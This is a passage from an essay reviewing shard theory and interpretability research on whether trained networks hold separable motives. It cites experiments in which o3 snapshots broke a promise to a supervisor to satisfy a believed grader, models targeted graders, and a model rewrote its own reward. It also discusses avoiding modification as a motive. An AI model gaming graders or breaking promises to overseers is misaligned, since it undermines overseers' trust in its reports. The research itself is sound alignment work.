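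The argument works for a shard that plans, but it doesn't show that the juice-shard would always oppose the wire. If the toddler has to choose between the wire and some juice, the shard's bids of 0 and 2 favor the juice. If she has to choose between the wire and her blocks, it bids 0 for both. To bid *against* the wire, it would have to predict that the wire will leave her with less juice later. It would also have to be active when there may be no juice in sight, which is when its gate should be nearly closed. An adult has many other shards that could bid against the wire, such as those for friends or children, and some would probably be active. But a pleasure-shard would bid for the wire, so the outcome depends on which shards are stronger.

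A shard can't steer the agent away from something it does by accident. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would press a lever hundreds of times an hour to stimulate themselves. The rats first pressed the lever while exploring, with no plan to wirehead, and the stimulation reinforced pressing.

Lang considered how an artificial agent might come to care about its reward register, the place in memory that holds the reward. He listed eight conditions:

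1. The agent reaches a human level of general competence.
2. Its training includes a strong bonus for exploring.
3. It learns to divide the world into many abstract concepts.
4. It understands that reinforcement learning is training it.
5. It thereby learns that it has a reward register.
6. The exploration bonus makes it curious about setting the register to a high value.
7. It is capable of doing so.
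8. Its curiosity suppresses the thought that the resulting update would change its goals.

Lang thought that none of the eight conditions could easily be dropped, but that each was reasonable enough to make the whole story plausible. If each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all eight hold is about 17%. The last condition is included because, by the wireheading argument, an agent that did think about the change to its goals would have a reason to leave the register alone.

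He also wrote that one needs to show why training *cannot* find such behavior. A commenter replied that this standard is too strict, because exploration is partly random and an agent might stumble on its register while it is still naive. The most anyone can show is that this is very unlikely. The commenter is right, and an agent that did stumble on its register would be in the same position as the rats and would need few of Lang's conditions.

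### Models that already know about graders

Unlike a baby, a language model reads about reward, graders and AI training long before its first reinforcement event. Turner's 2022 argument against expecting agents to seek reward relied partly on the claim that reward-seeking would have to take hold early, before an agent knew what reward was. He has since withdrawn that claim for language models, and accepts that reinforcement could strengthen shards that seek reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce what his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing it without reward.

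Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a milder tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

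A snapshot from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers also tested preferences that don't matter, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, snapshots from later in training chose the grader's preference more often, while their choices between users, the leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

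The experiment is a bit like emptying the juice pouch while the toddler watches, since the researchers tried to change only a belief and the behavior changed with it. It is good evidence that reinforcement can connect a concept the model already had to its behavior, but it does not show that the model has a reward-shard. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In the second case, the grader is just a fact in the world model that other shards respond to.

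A grader's approval is also different from the number in the register. Turner cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model could rewrite its own reward function but did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Højmark and colleagues describe one o3 snapshot that came close to Turner's definition. A user asked for an odd number, accompanying data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. But they picked that case as an illustration, and on the tests they designed to bring out reward-seeking, the snapshots' final actions targeted the grader in 39–42% of cases, which is often but not "reliably".

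### What makes it juice

It is hard to say what makes "juice" the correct label for a pattern of activity. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly value things they infer, such as trees or other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They also want those things to be real, so someone who wants a friend to be happy isn't satisfied by a grimace that looks like a smile. Yet the concept may match nothing in the world, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth's problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in an agent's model. A 2021 follow-up treats this as one of several related problems that people had been conflating.

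Shard theory has a reasonable answer to part of this. A planning juice-shard scores a plan by what the toddler's *present* world model predicts, not by what she will believe afterward. Suppose she could take a pill that would convince her she was drinking juice. Her present model predicts that the pill would give her a false belief and no juice, so the shard doesn't bid for it. She can therefore care about real juice even though everything the shard responds to is inside her head. If her model is wrong, though, the shard will bid based on its mistaken predictions. A ghost-shard, for example, would keep bidding for plans to please ghosts that don't exist.

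The rewards that formed the shard don't settle what it is about, either. If all the baby's juice was apple juice in pouches, every reward fits the concepts "juice", "apple juice", "sweet drink" and "whatever is in a pouch". Lang imagines someone who develops a desire to see apples, later starts to value art as well, and then buys pictures of apples. One could say that the person is misapplying the desire, or that it was only ever about how apples look.

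A researcher could show the toddler water in a pouch and juice in a cup, and record when the pattern is active. If it is also active when the toddler sees orange paint in a glass, she may be mistaking the paint for juice, or her concept may simply be "orange liquid". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Her response to a closer look helps distinguish the two possibilities. If the pattern fades and the shard stops bidding when she smells the paint, it makes sense to call the first response a mistake.

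The same doubt applies to features that researchers have already labeled. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) describes a steering vector that runs from human grading to automated grading. A tool that lists the words associated with each end returned mostly code formatting and words about computers and robots for the automated end, and words like "thoughtful" and "warmly" for the human end. Steering with the vector changed the model's personality more broadly than one would expect from these words. The vector may be about machines as well as graders.

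Concepts also change. Suppose a child learns that some of what she called juice is "juice drink", which contains hardly any fruit. Her old concept was a unit vector $v$, and the shard's bid is twice the component of a concept along $v$. If the two new concepts are $v + 0.5u$ and $v - 0.5u$, with $u$ at right angles to $v$, the shard bids 2 for both. If her brain instead keeps $v$ for real juice and stores juice drink in a new direction at right angles to it, the shard bids 2 for juice and 0 for juice drink. What she wants after the lesson therefore depends on how her brain happens to store the distinction. Later rewards may not correct the result, since both drinks are sweet.

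### A concept, a link and a gate

A shard that is about something needs a concept of that thing, a link that turns the concept into bids, and a gate that determines when the link operates. Researchers have found concepts in trained networks and links from some of these concepts to behavior, but the evidence for gates is indirect.

The concept can be present without any sign of a motive. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a language model's activations whether the model would answer correctly. The network predicted about as well when it could use fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer. Setting the top 1% to zero in one early layer cut the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, but had little effect on its recall of facts. Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence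 preliminary. Even if it is confirmed, a model that represents its chance of success need not have a motive to succeed.

Anthropic's 2026 assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to showing all three parts. Researchers studied a somewhat different version of the model with a tool that gives short verbal descriptions of activations. These descriptions are sometimes made up, so the researchers compared them with activation directions for being graded. In some coding environments, the model often represented a grader without mentioning it, and this increased as training went on. The researchers could not find this concept with sparse autoencoders, which is discouraging for attempts to find shards that way.

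To test the link, they steered the model away from the concept, which made it less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for behavior in those environments also fell, while the substance of its solutions stayed mostly the same. The grader concept therefore influenced what the model wrote, but only in rather superficial ways.

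The concept was much less active when Anthropic's own staff used the model for real work. This is not quite a gate, because a gate should be able to close while the concept is still active. Another result fits better: when the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, although awareness of the grader fell only modestly. Anthropic concludes that other features of the prompts also affect the habits. A shard theorist could say instead that the new context had partly closed the gate between the concept and the habits. Steering against the concept under the edited prompts would help decide between these readings, because it should have much less effect than before if the gate has closed.

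## Where one shard ends and another begins

Soon after Pope and Turner's essay appeared, a commenter asked how many neurons a shard has, whether that number changes over time, and whether training ever moves a neuron from one shard to another. These questions assume that a shard has a definite boundary. Turner later conceded that it may not, since what he called an "ice cream" shard and a "cookie" shard may also be modeled as a single "sweet food" shard. The choice matters in practice because someone who wants to rid a child of a craving for cookies would want to know whether her fondness for ice cream will go too.

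### One sweet tooth or two

Suppose a girl eats ice cream with her father at the beach and cookies at her grandmother's house. Her brain represents ice cream as $v + 0.5u$ and cookies as $v - 0.5u$, where $v$ is a pattern common to sweet foods and $u$, at right angles to it, is what distinguishes the two. One set of connections checks for $v$ and adds 2 to the score of eating whatever she is looking at. She asks for ice cream only at the beach and for cookies only at her grandmother's. The number of shards she has depends on how we divide them:

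| Way of dividing | Two influences are one shard if | Her shards |
|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement history** | similar rewards built them | One if any sugar counts as similar, two if only the same food does |
| **Activation direction** | the same pattern activates them | One if we look for $v$, two if we look for the whole patterns |
| **Behavior** | they show up in the same situations | Two |
| **Direction in the parameters** | the same weights produce them | One |

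Where activation directions put the boundaries between shards depends on the tool used to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder with few directions might learn only $v$, while one with more might learn a separate direction for each food. Interpretability researchers call this feature splitting. Behavior is also an unreliable guide, because different sets of shards can produce exactly the same policy, as with the bids for juice and company. The weights look more promising, because in this example they give the same answer whatever we call the foods. But we were given labels for the connections in this example, which we wouldn't have for a real network.

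### Imprints without a location

One skeptic argued online that there is nothing to find. In the skeptic's view, shards leave imprints on a network through gradient descent, but there is no reason to expect the imprints to be concentrated in any one part of its activations or weights.

A reply agreed that a shard needn't occupy a particular set of weights, or line up with neurons or layers. It concluded that researchers need a different representation of the weights, one that follows the steps of the algorithm the network has learned. A change of representation can make something that is spread out easy to locate. In a one-second sound recording, for example, a pure tone affects nearly all of the 44,100 samples, but if we describe the same recording by its frequencies, the tone is a single entry.

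The skeptic answered that the more complicated algorithms of language models depend on machinery around the network, so they aren't concentrated in its internal computation. Even to write a sentence, a model must read back the words it has already produced, and interpretability researchers rarely include this loop in their analysis. The point is fair, because if a model writes "I should check whether this is kind" and then acts on the sentence, part of what steers it is in the text. But the weights that produced the sentence and responded to it are in the network, so the loop makes a shard harder to trace without showing that it has no parts there. The reply to the skeptic is weak for a different reason, because it shows only that a better representation could exist.

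### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such a representation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and splits it into a sum of vectors, one for each mechanism:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

The components should be chosen so that only a few of them matter for any given input. The original method was slow and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical version and tested it on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a further version to a small language model with 67 million parameters.

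They build each component from simpler pieces called subcomponents. A subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix $W$, checks how much of one activation pattern $v_c$ is present, and adds that much of another pattern $u_c$:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A second network learns to estimate the importance $g$, between 0 and 1, of each subcomponent for each word of text. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a number between $g$ and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. Training penalizes both high importances and changes in the model's output. The method picks some of the multipliers at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible.

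The unimportant pieces have to be removable in *any* combination. In Turner's example, someone might describe the girl's single connection, with its bid of 2, as three parts: an ice-cream part worth 2, a cookie part worth 2 and a correction worth −2. When she sees ice cream, removing the cookie part and the correction together leaves the correct bid of 2. But removing only the correction raises the bid to 4, and removing only the cookie part lowers it to 0, so the description fails. A description without the correction also fails, because each remaining part would have to supply the whole bid by itself, and together they would give 4. Under this rule, the girl therefore has one mechanism for sweet food. She could have two if her brain had separate connections for the two foods.

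This is the best answer so far to whether something is one shard or two, because it depends on how the network works rather than on an observer's taste. Real networks satisfy the rule only roughly. Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 active subcomponents in their model, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one word. When they kept only those that mattered, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. When they searched hard enough, they also found combinations that changed the output drastically, although they don't think a good decomposition should withstand every possible attack.

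A subcomponent is also much smaller than a shard, which would presumably involve many matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues devised a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components, but rarely used it because the subcomponents were usually understandable on their own. For shard theory, the clustering matters most. Even some individual subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when their input pattern was strongly present and the other when its opposite was. A later maze network, with keys and gems, likewise uses some of the same channels for different targets.

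Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that networks larger than toy models have "true" mechanisms at all. The model they studied had learned only to predict text, so it would have no shards under the 2022 definition, however well they divided it.

### Dividing up the learning

Jacob Drori's definition in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* includes reinforcement again. He proposes training a sparse autoencoder on the updates that reinforcement learning makes to the weights, and calling each learned direction a shard. If rewards for ice cream and for cookies change the girl's brain in the same direction, she has one shard for both. Drori wanted something he could turn into code, and says he chose his definitions somewhat arbitrarily.

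The practical obstacles are memory, the size of the autoencoder and the possibility that each update needs too many directions. To shrink the autoencoder, Drori points to *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), whose method stores directions in compressed form. He thinks about a hundred directions per update, as in a standard autoencoder, may be enough.

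More memory wouldn't solve two other problems. One update usually averages over a whole batch of episodes, so it could combine a reward for juice with a reward for tidying up. A standard autoencoder also doesn't allow negative amounts of a direction, so it would need one direction for strengthening the girl's taste for cookies and an opposite one for weakening it. Read literally, the definition would count these as two shards.

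Drori also expects existing decomposition methods to find the directions that correspond to a shard's computations. Those methods divide a finished network, while his autoencoder divides the changes made to it, so they may give different results. Suppose a language model learned from text how to flatter people, and reward then made it flatter them more often. The update might alter only a few connections that trigger flattery, while the component in the finished network would include everything the model uses to compose a compliment. The component is probably more useful for predicting the model's behavior, because it shows what the model does and not just what reward changed.

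### How sparse the updates are

Drori's hope that a few directions will be enough comes from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared the weights of ten language models before and after reinforcement learning, across seven algorithms. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not noticeably changed, compared with only 6% to 15% after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. In two experiments, they repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost exactly the same model. Drori reports a common intuition that reinforcement learning merely boosts or suppresses a few circuits the model already has, which would fit these results.

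But training that changes only a few of the weights can still change them in many independent directions. In a model with 7 billion weights, 5% is 350 million. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices and had nearly the maximum possible rank, so no small set of the read-and-add patterns described above could reproduce them exactly. If training had only boosted a few simple circuits, we would expect a lower rank. This isn't conclusive, since a few strong patterns with faint noise on top would also have full rank.

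Much of the sparsity also seems to come from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that at each step about 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% are unchanged in the 16-bit format the model computes with. A weight changes in this format only if the update is larger than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the update must exceed about 0.00008, but a typical update in this kind of training is around 0.000003, some 26 times too small. A more precise copy of the weights keeps the small changes, which can add up over many steps. To capture everything reward does, a researcher would need to record the updates from this copy, and those updates would hardly be sparse.

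*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only amplifies the pattern and that reinforcement learning really does favor certain weights for large changes. For example, the changed weights overlap less than expected by chance with the weights that contribute most to each layer's main directions. Even if so, a preference for certain weights would not determine the number of directions.

It also matters whether a second training run would produce the same shards. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs differing only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. But two runs can change the same weights in different directions, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) concludes that different reinforcement-learned models "randomly seek a shortcut in the parameter space" instead of converging on shared directions. If so, two networks with the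 same rewards and nearly the same behavior could have no shards in common under Drori's definition. We wouldn't say that two people who love cookies have no shards in common merely because different neurons are responsible. Parameter directions may therefore work well for telling shards apart within one network but poorly for deciding whether two networks have the same shard.

### Forty-three directions out of five hundred

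Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, tried something close to Drori's experiment, but with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Rosser computed how each of 5,000 example answers would change a language model's weights, then looked for 500 directions that could be combined to rebuild these changes. To keep the problem manageable, the fine-tuning adjusted only 2.2 million added weights, and Rosser compressed each change to 6,800 numbers. Working from single examples also avoids the problem of mixed batches.

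For each direction, Rosser took the 20 examples that used it most and measured how similar their changes were, on a scale where 1 means they all point the same way. Only 43 directions scored above 0.1, and only five scored above 0.5. Those five were for short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. The directions corresponded to kinds of task, not to subjects such as science or history.

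Some of these directions also controlled behavior. Moving the weights along one direction raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero. This direction had scored only 0.103. The direction for yes-or-no answers had scored 0.647, but moving the weights along it raised the share of those answers by only 12 percentage points. So a direction whose training examples cluster closely won't necessarily have a large effect on behavior.

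This modestly supports Drori's hope that a few directions will be enough, since most of the 500 directions were noise or vague mixtures. The problem of the ice cream and the cookies remains, because grammar correction turned up as three separate directions and writing code as five. How broad the directions were also depended on the size of the penalty that pushes the method toward sparse answers. At the penalty Rosser used, a typical direction drew on about 100 examples. With a tenth of that penalty, it drew on about 2,500 and blended unrelated patterns, and with ten times the penalty the method found nothing.

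### Features that act together

Another approach is to leave the weights alone and see which features become active together. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to do this on a language model with 2 billion parameters. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of China, and linked features in neighboring layers if their activity from word to word had a correlation above 0.9. After they removed features active in all sorts of text, the remaining links formed separate groups, which they call modules.

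The modules were consistent across contexts. For example, questions about capitals and questions about currencies yielded identical China modules. Switching off the China module and amplifying the Nigeria module made the model answer "Abuja" when asked for China's capital. Such swaps between countries worked 96% of the time, and changing both the country and the kind of fact worked 90% of the time. This is close to the independence in Turner's 2024 definition, in which one part can change while the other stays the same.

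The method did much worse on verbs. Swapping one verb for another worked 48% of the time, and changing both the verb and the task worked only 19% of the time. When the researchers steered toward the past tense of "sink", the model sometimes produced "sought" or "slid", so the supposed module for "sink" may have been for words beginning with *s*. For verbs and translations, they also had to combine several modules to represent a single word or task, so the number of modules per word was partly their decision.

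Even the successful modules are groups of facts, not motives. A model that answers "Abuja" instead of "Beijing" is treating the question as one about Nigeria, but it doesn't favor Nigeria. In the terms used earlier, the China module is a concept that a shard could be about, and there is no evidence that it is linked to bids. The questions couldn't have revealed such a link, because each had one right answer and the model had nothing to gain or give up. To look for motives in this way, researchers would have to collect modules from situations in which the model chooses between, say, flattering a user and correcting them. A group of features would be a candidate if changing it altered those choices but not the model's answers to factual questions.

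### How much of this is convention

One of shard theory's developers suggested early on that shards might have no sharp edges. He pointed out that a three-layer network trained by reinforcement learning can equally well be viewed as one agent or as three agents that pass messages, and the training is the same either way. Some views are more useful than others because parts of a network can specialize. If only the third layer learned from rewards for helping people, it would make sense to treat that layer as having a value of its own. Since real specialization is much messier, he described a network as having a continuous spread of possible inner agents, with shards as the dense regions.

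On this view, counting shards is like counting mountains. The international mountaineering federation lists 82 summits above 4,000 meters in the Alps, partly because it requires each to rise at least 30 meters above the nearest pass. A stricter rule would give a shorter list. The rule is a convention, but the shape of the ground limits which places any reasonable rule could count as summits.

Something similar seems true of the sweet foods. Suppose a boy's bid for cookies is 4, of which 2 comes from a weight that all sweet foods share and 2 from a weight for cookies alone, and that his bid for ice cream divides in the same way. Cookies make him sick, and the resulting update lowers his bid for them by 2, taking 1 from each weight because both contributed equally. His bid for cookies is now 2 and his bid for ice cream is 3. His bid for ice cream should have fallen to 2 if he had a single sweet-food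 shard and stayed at 4 if he had two separate shards, so both descriptions are off by 1. Half of any such change to one liking carries over to the other, and we can't express that by counting his shards.

This suggests judging a division by how well it predicts what else will change when training, illness or a researcher changes one part. It should also have fewer parts than a list of everything the agent does. By this standard, treating the boy's tastes as one shared part and two specific ones is better than calling them one shard or two. Grouping his taste for cookies with his fear of dogs would be clearly worse, unless the two strengthened and weakened together.

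The best division can also depend on its purpose. A dentist who wants the boy to eat less sugar can treat his tastes for sweets as one shard and try to change what they have in common. His grandmother, who wants him to enjoy her cookies again, needs to know about the part specific to cookies.

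## Tests for a shard in a trained network

A way of dividing a network into shards is useful if it predicts what will happen when someone changes the network or its surroundings. Most of the definitions imply such predictions, and five experiments would test them. No single experiment is enough, because something other than a shard could pass it.

### Five tests

In a *context test*, researchers change a cue while keeping the available outcomes the same. Suppose that in training, mazes with red walls contained only cheese and mazes with blue walls contained only a gem, each worth a reward of 10. The researchers then put both objects in every maze, equally far from the mouse. If red and blue walls activate different shards, the mouse should go for the cheese between red walls and the gem between blue ones. If it chooses the same object regardless of color, it fails. This test suits definitions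 based on behavior, including Kwa's behavioral signs. A mouse with a single utility function might also pass, because it has never collected a gem between red walls and may expect no reward for one there.

In a *selectivity test*, researchers edit the network's activations or weights. The edit should strengthen or weaken one pursuit wherever it is available, without affecting the mouse's other pursuits or its ability to find its way. A random edit of the same size should not do this. The test suits definitions of a shard as a circuit or as a direction in the parameters. An edit that only stops the network from detecting the cheese can pass, so researchers would also have to check that the network still represents the cheese's location.

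Turner's 2024 definition also requires a *combination test*, which compares behavior under neither edit, each edit alone, and both together. Suppose one edit makes a mouse collect ten more pieces of cheese, and another makes it collect ten more gems. The two influences are nearly independent if the mouse collects nine more of each with both edits, but not if it collects ten more gems and no extra cheese. Researchers should decide beforehand how much interference to tolerate. A machine that computed two terms of one utility function on separate chips would pass this test.

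To apply the 2022 definition, researchers would need a *history test*. They would train copies of a network with rewards in different situations, then check whether each copy pursues a thing most strongly in situations like those where it was rewarded. Mini and colleagues came close to this when they compared 15 maze networks that had found cheese in regions of different sizes. Such networks share a design, so it can't explain the differences between them. But a single utility function learned from limited experience could also differ from copy to copy.

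Finally, an *outcome test* checks whether a network's pursuit of something depends on the outcome it predicts, as it should if shards are small goal-seekers. Researchers can block the usual route or make the outcome undesirable, as psychologists do with rats. Blocking the route is a weak test for a network that receives the whole maze as input, because a stored rule could respond to the new wall. Making the outcome undesirable is harder, because a finished network no longer learns. Researchers could train it a little further in tiny mazes where the mouse starts beside the cheese and loses reward by touching it. If the mouse has only stored a move for each square, it should still run across a large maze and stop just short of the cheese. If its long trips depend on how good it predicts the cheese will be, it should stop making them. However, the extra training could mislead researchers by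 also changing the moves for distant squares, which depend on some of the same weights. Passing either version of the test would not rule out a single utility function.

A reflex should fail the outcome test but could pass the other four. Failing one test therefore counts against one definition of a shard, and the other definitions may still apply.

### A network that collects keys and a gem

A master's student at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, trained a network to play a maze game called Heist. Each level contains a gem and up to three keys, which open the locks on the way to the gem. When all three keys are present, the agent has to collect the blue one first, then the green, then the red. Only the gem brings reward. The network has 5 convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese-seeking network, and learned to reach the gem almost every time.

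The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object at the end of each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in about 93% of trials. An agent that planned only to reach the gem would have ignored the keys, since they no longer opened anything. The result fits Pope and Turner's account, because fetching the blue key had eventually led to reward whenever there was one in training. But a mere habit of going to the blue key would produce the same result. The experiment is also not a history test, which would require a second network trained with the keys in another order.

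The student found that adding the same number to every activation in a layer could change the agent's target. Adding 4.8 in the fourth convolutional layer made the agent go to the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first in 52%. The agent could still find its way around, although it more often collected nothing when the shift was very large. Steering vectors for particular objects, like those from the cheese maze, were much less effective.

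This appears to pass the selectivity test, but adding a constant everywhere moves the activations along a single direction. Different points on that line produce different targets, with blue at 0, green at +4.8 and red at −5.8. If each want had its own direction, as in Turner's example of food and parents, moving further along a direction should strengthen the same want. This method also can't switch on two pursuits together, because a layer can't be at two points on the line at once.

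The same pattern appeared without any such shift. The student recorded one run through a T-shaped maze and compared the activations at each step when each of the four objects was at the end. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. These levels rose and fell together during the run, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

These activations seem to track how much of the game remains. They are strongly negative in regions that the agent still has to visit and rise to near zero once it has collected what is there. The average in one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a level. Adding 4.8 may therefore make the network act as though the agent already had the blue key, which is more like a false belief about its progress than a new desire for green keys. A useful test would be to keep the shift in place after the agent takes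 the green key. If the agent behaves as though it already has the blue key, it should go on to the red one, but if it only prefers green to blue, it should go back for the blue one. This explanation doesn't cover the shift toward the red key, which the student could not fully explain.

In another edit, the student set the activations to zero in the regions covering three arms of the cross, and the agent always went to the fourth, although no arm was blocked. But after the student shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the edited arms whatever they contained. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. The edit controls where the agent goes, but it gives no evidence that the agent has a separate desire for each object.

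Superposition could have hidden a distinct feature for each object, so the student trained sparse autoencoders on two of the network's layers. Each autoencoder had four times as many features as its layer had channels and preserved nearly all of the network's performance. A single feature could still send the agent to different objects, depending on how strongly the student activated it.

These results are evidence against there being one circuit per goal. The cheese channels in the earlier maze network may have looked specialized only because cheese was the one object worth seeking. The key-and-gem network has specialized detectors in its first layer, where five channels identify the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. But its later layers seem to use the same circuitry to pursue all these objects.

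The agent never had to choose between keys in training, which weakens the case against separate shards. It always had to take them in the same order, so one routine for reaching the next object was enough. A network that often had to choose between objects might have developed more separate parts.

The student tested only one environment and one small architecture, and took most results from a single training snapshot. Most successful edits to single channels used values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Adding a constant might also work through a different pathway from the one the network normally uses to choose a target. Setting activations to zero stays within the normal range, so it is better evidence of how the network works.

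### Transplanting goals

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up from the MATS training program, describes experiments on an agent that pursues many more things. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, and earns reward for a long list of achievements such as gathering wood, making tools and killing monsters. Its network is a transformer with about 5 million weights.

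The researcher first looked for goals in the agent's activations. Classifiers trained on the activations could predict the agent's next achievement quite accurately, but so could classifiers that saw only the state of the game, because the agent's situation usually makes the next step obvious. Steering the agent with the directions that the activation classifiers had learned did not change what it pursued.

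Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the network further, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows or making torches, with a penalty that kept most weights close to their original values. Copying the 500 to 50,000 weights that had changed most, out of 5 million, into the original network made it about as good at the new task as the retrained copy. Retraining on the same task with different random seeds also changed many of the same weights, which suggests that those weights are related to the task.

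When given transplants for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both. This is the best result on the combination test from any of these game-playing networks, and it is relevant to the idea that shards are directions in the parameters. The researcher compares the original agent's behavior to shards that activate under certain conditions, and suggests that the extra training may have strengthened some of them.

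The transplants might have created new pursuits rather than transferred existing ones. They also worked for placing stone on lava, which the original training never rewarded, although doing so may have helped the agent get around. Removing a pursuit would be better evidence than adding one, because researchers can only remove what is already there. The researcher measured success only at the new tasks, so we don't know whether the transplants left the agent's other pursuits intact.

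### Networks that plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied networks trained to play it by reinforcement learning. These networks carry memory from one move to the next, and they run through their three layers three times before each move. Their designers did not give them a model of the game or a method for searching through moves.

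*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network represents a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also paces in circles at the start of some levels, which gives it more time to compute.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct outcome tests in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simple classifiers to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In five hand-designed levels, they added a wall across a planned route after the first step, and the network planned another way round each time. In five other levels, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the network switched to it in three and kept its old plan in two.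 They suggest that the network may treat some plans as complete and stop searching.

These are only ten examples, and stored rules might explain them. Editing the plan gives stronger evidence. In 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. The researchers changed the last layer's activations to make it take the long path. It did so and still solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. When they tried to make it push a box along a longer route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

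*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a wall changes the network's plan. Certain channels each represent one direction of movement, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. When the researchers forced these values to be positive in one level, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

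Erasing what the 59 route-storing channels carried over from the previous step reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The team found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks trained from different random starts.

Two possible routes for a box also suppress each other until the stronger one wins. This resembles shards outbidding one another, but both routes lead to the same target, so the competition doesn't show that the network has two values.

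Sokoban provides much better evidence of planning than the cheese maze does. The Sokoban network plans routes for the boxes even in levels that don't contain the agent, and the 2025 path-channel study calls it a mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. But the network seems to have only one goal, getting boxes onto targets, and Turner's 2024 definition excludes networks that plan toward a single goal. The Sokoban network may therefore have no shards in his sense, even though it does best on the outcome test.

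The network's preferences also differ slightly from the reward it was trained on. In training, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the values along a planned route don't fall as the route gets longer. The network usually picks shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths, which would not be expected from a utility function that subtracted 0.1 per step.

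Nobody has devalued the outcome in these experiments. In the closest case, the network sometimes plans to push two boxes onto one target, then finds another target for one of them. But the network had already encountered occupied targets in training, so this is not a devaluation test like Adams and Dickinson's.

### What nobody has tried

AI systems can now do some of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents without internet access a trained Sokoban network and had them investigate whether it plans. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' study. The underlying models may have seen that study in training, but this can't be the main explanation, because other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings. The agents were better at reading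 concepts from activations than at using those concepts to change the network's behavior, which selectivity and combination tests require.

No one has run all five tests on any of the four networks. A better candidate would be a network whose goals often compete during training, with several copies that each have a different reward history. Researchers could then check whether the parts that pass the selectivity and combination tests are also strongest in the situations where reward reinforced them.

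| | Cheese maze | Keys and gem | Craftax | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Context** | Weak evidence that straight-line distance matters | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
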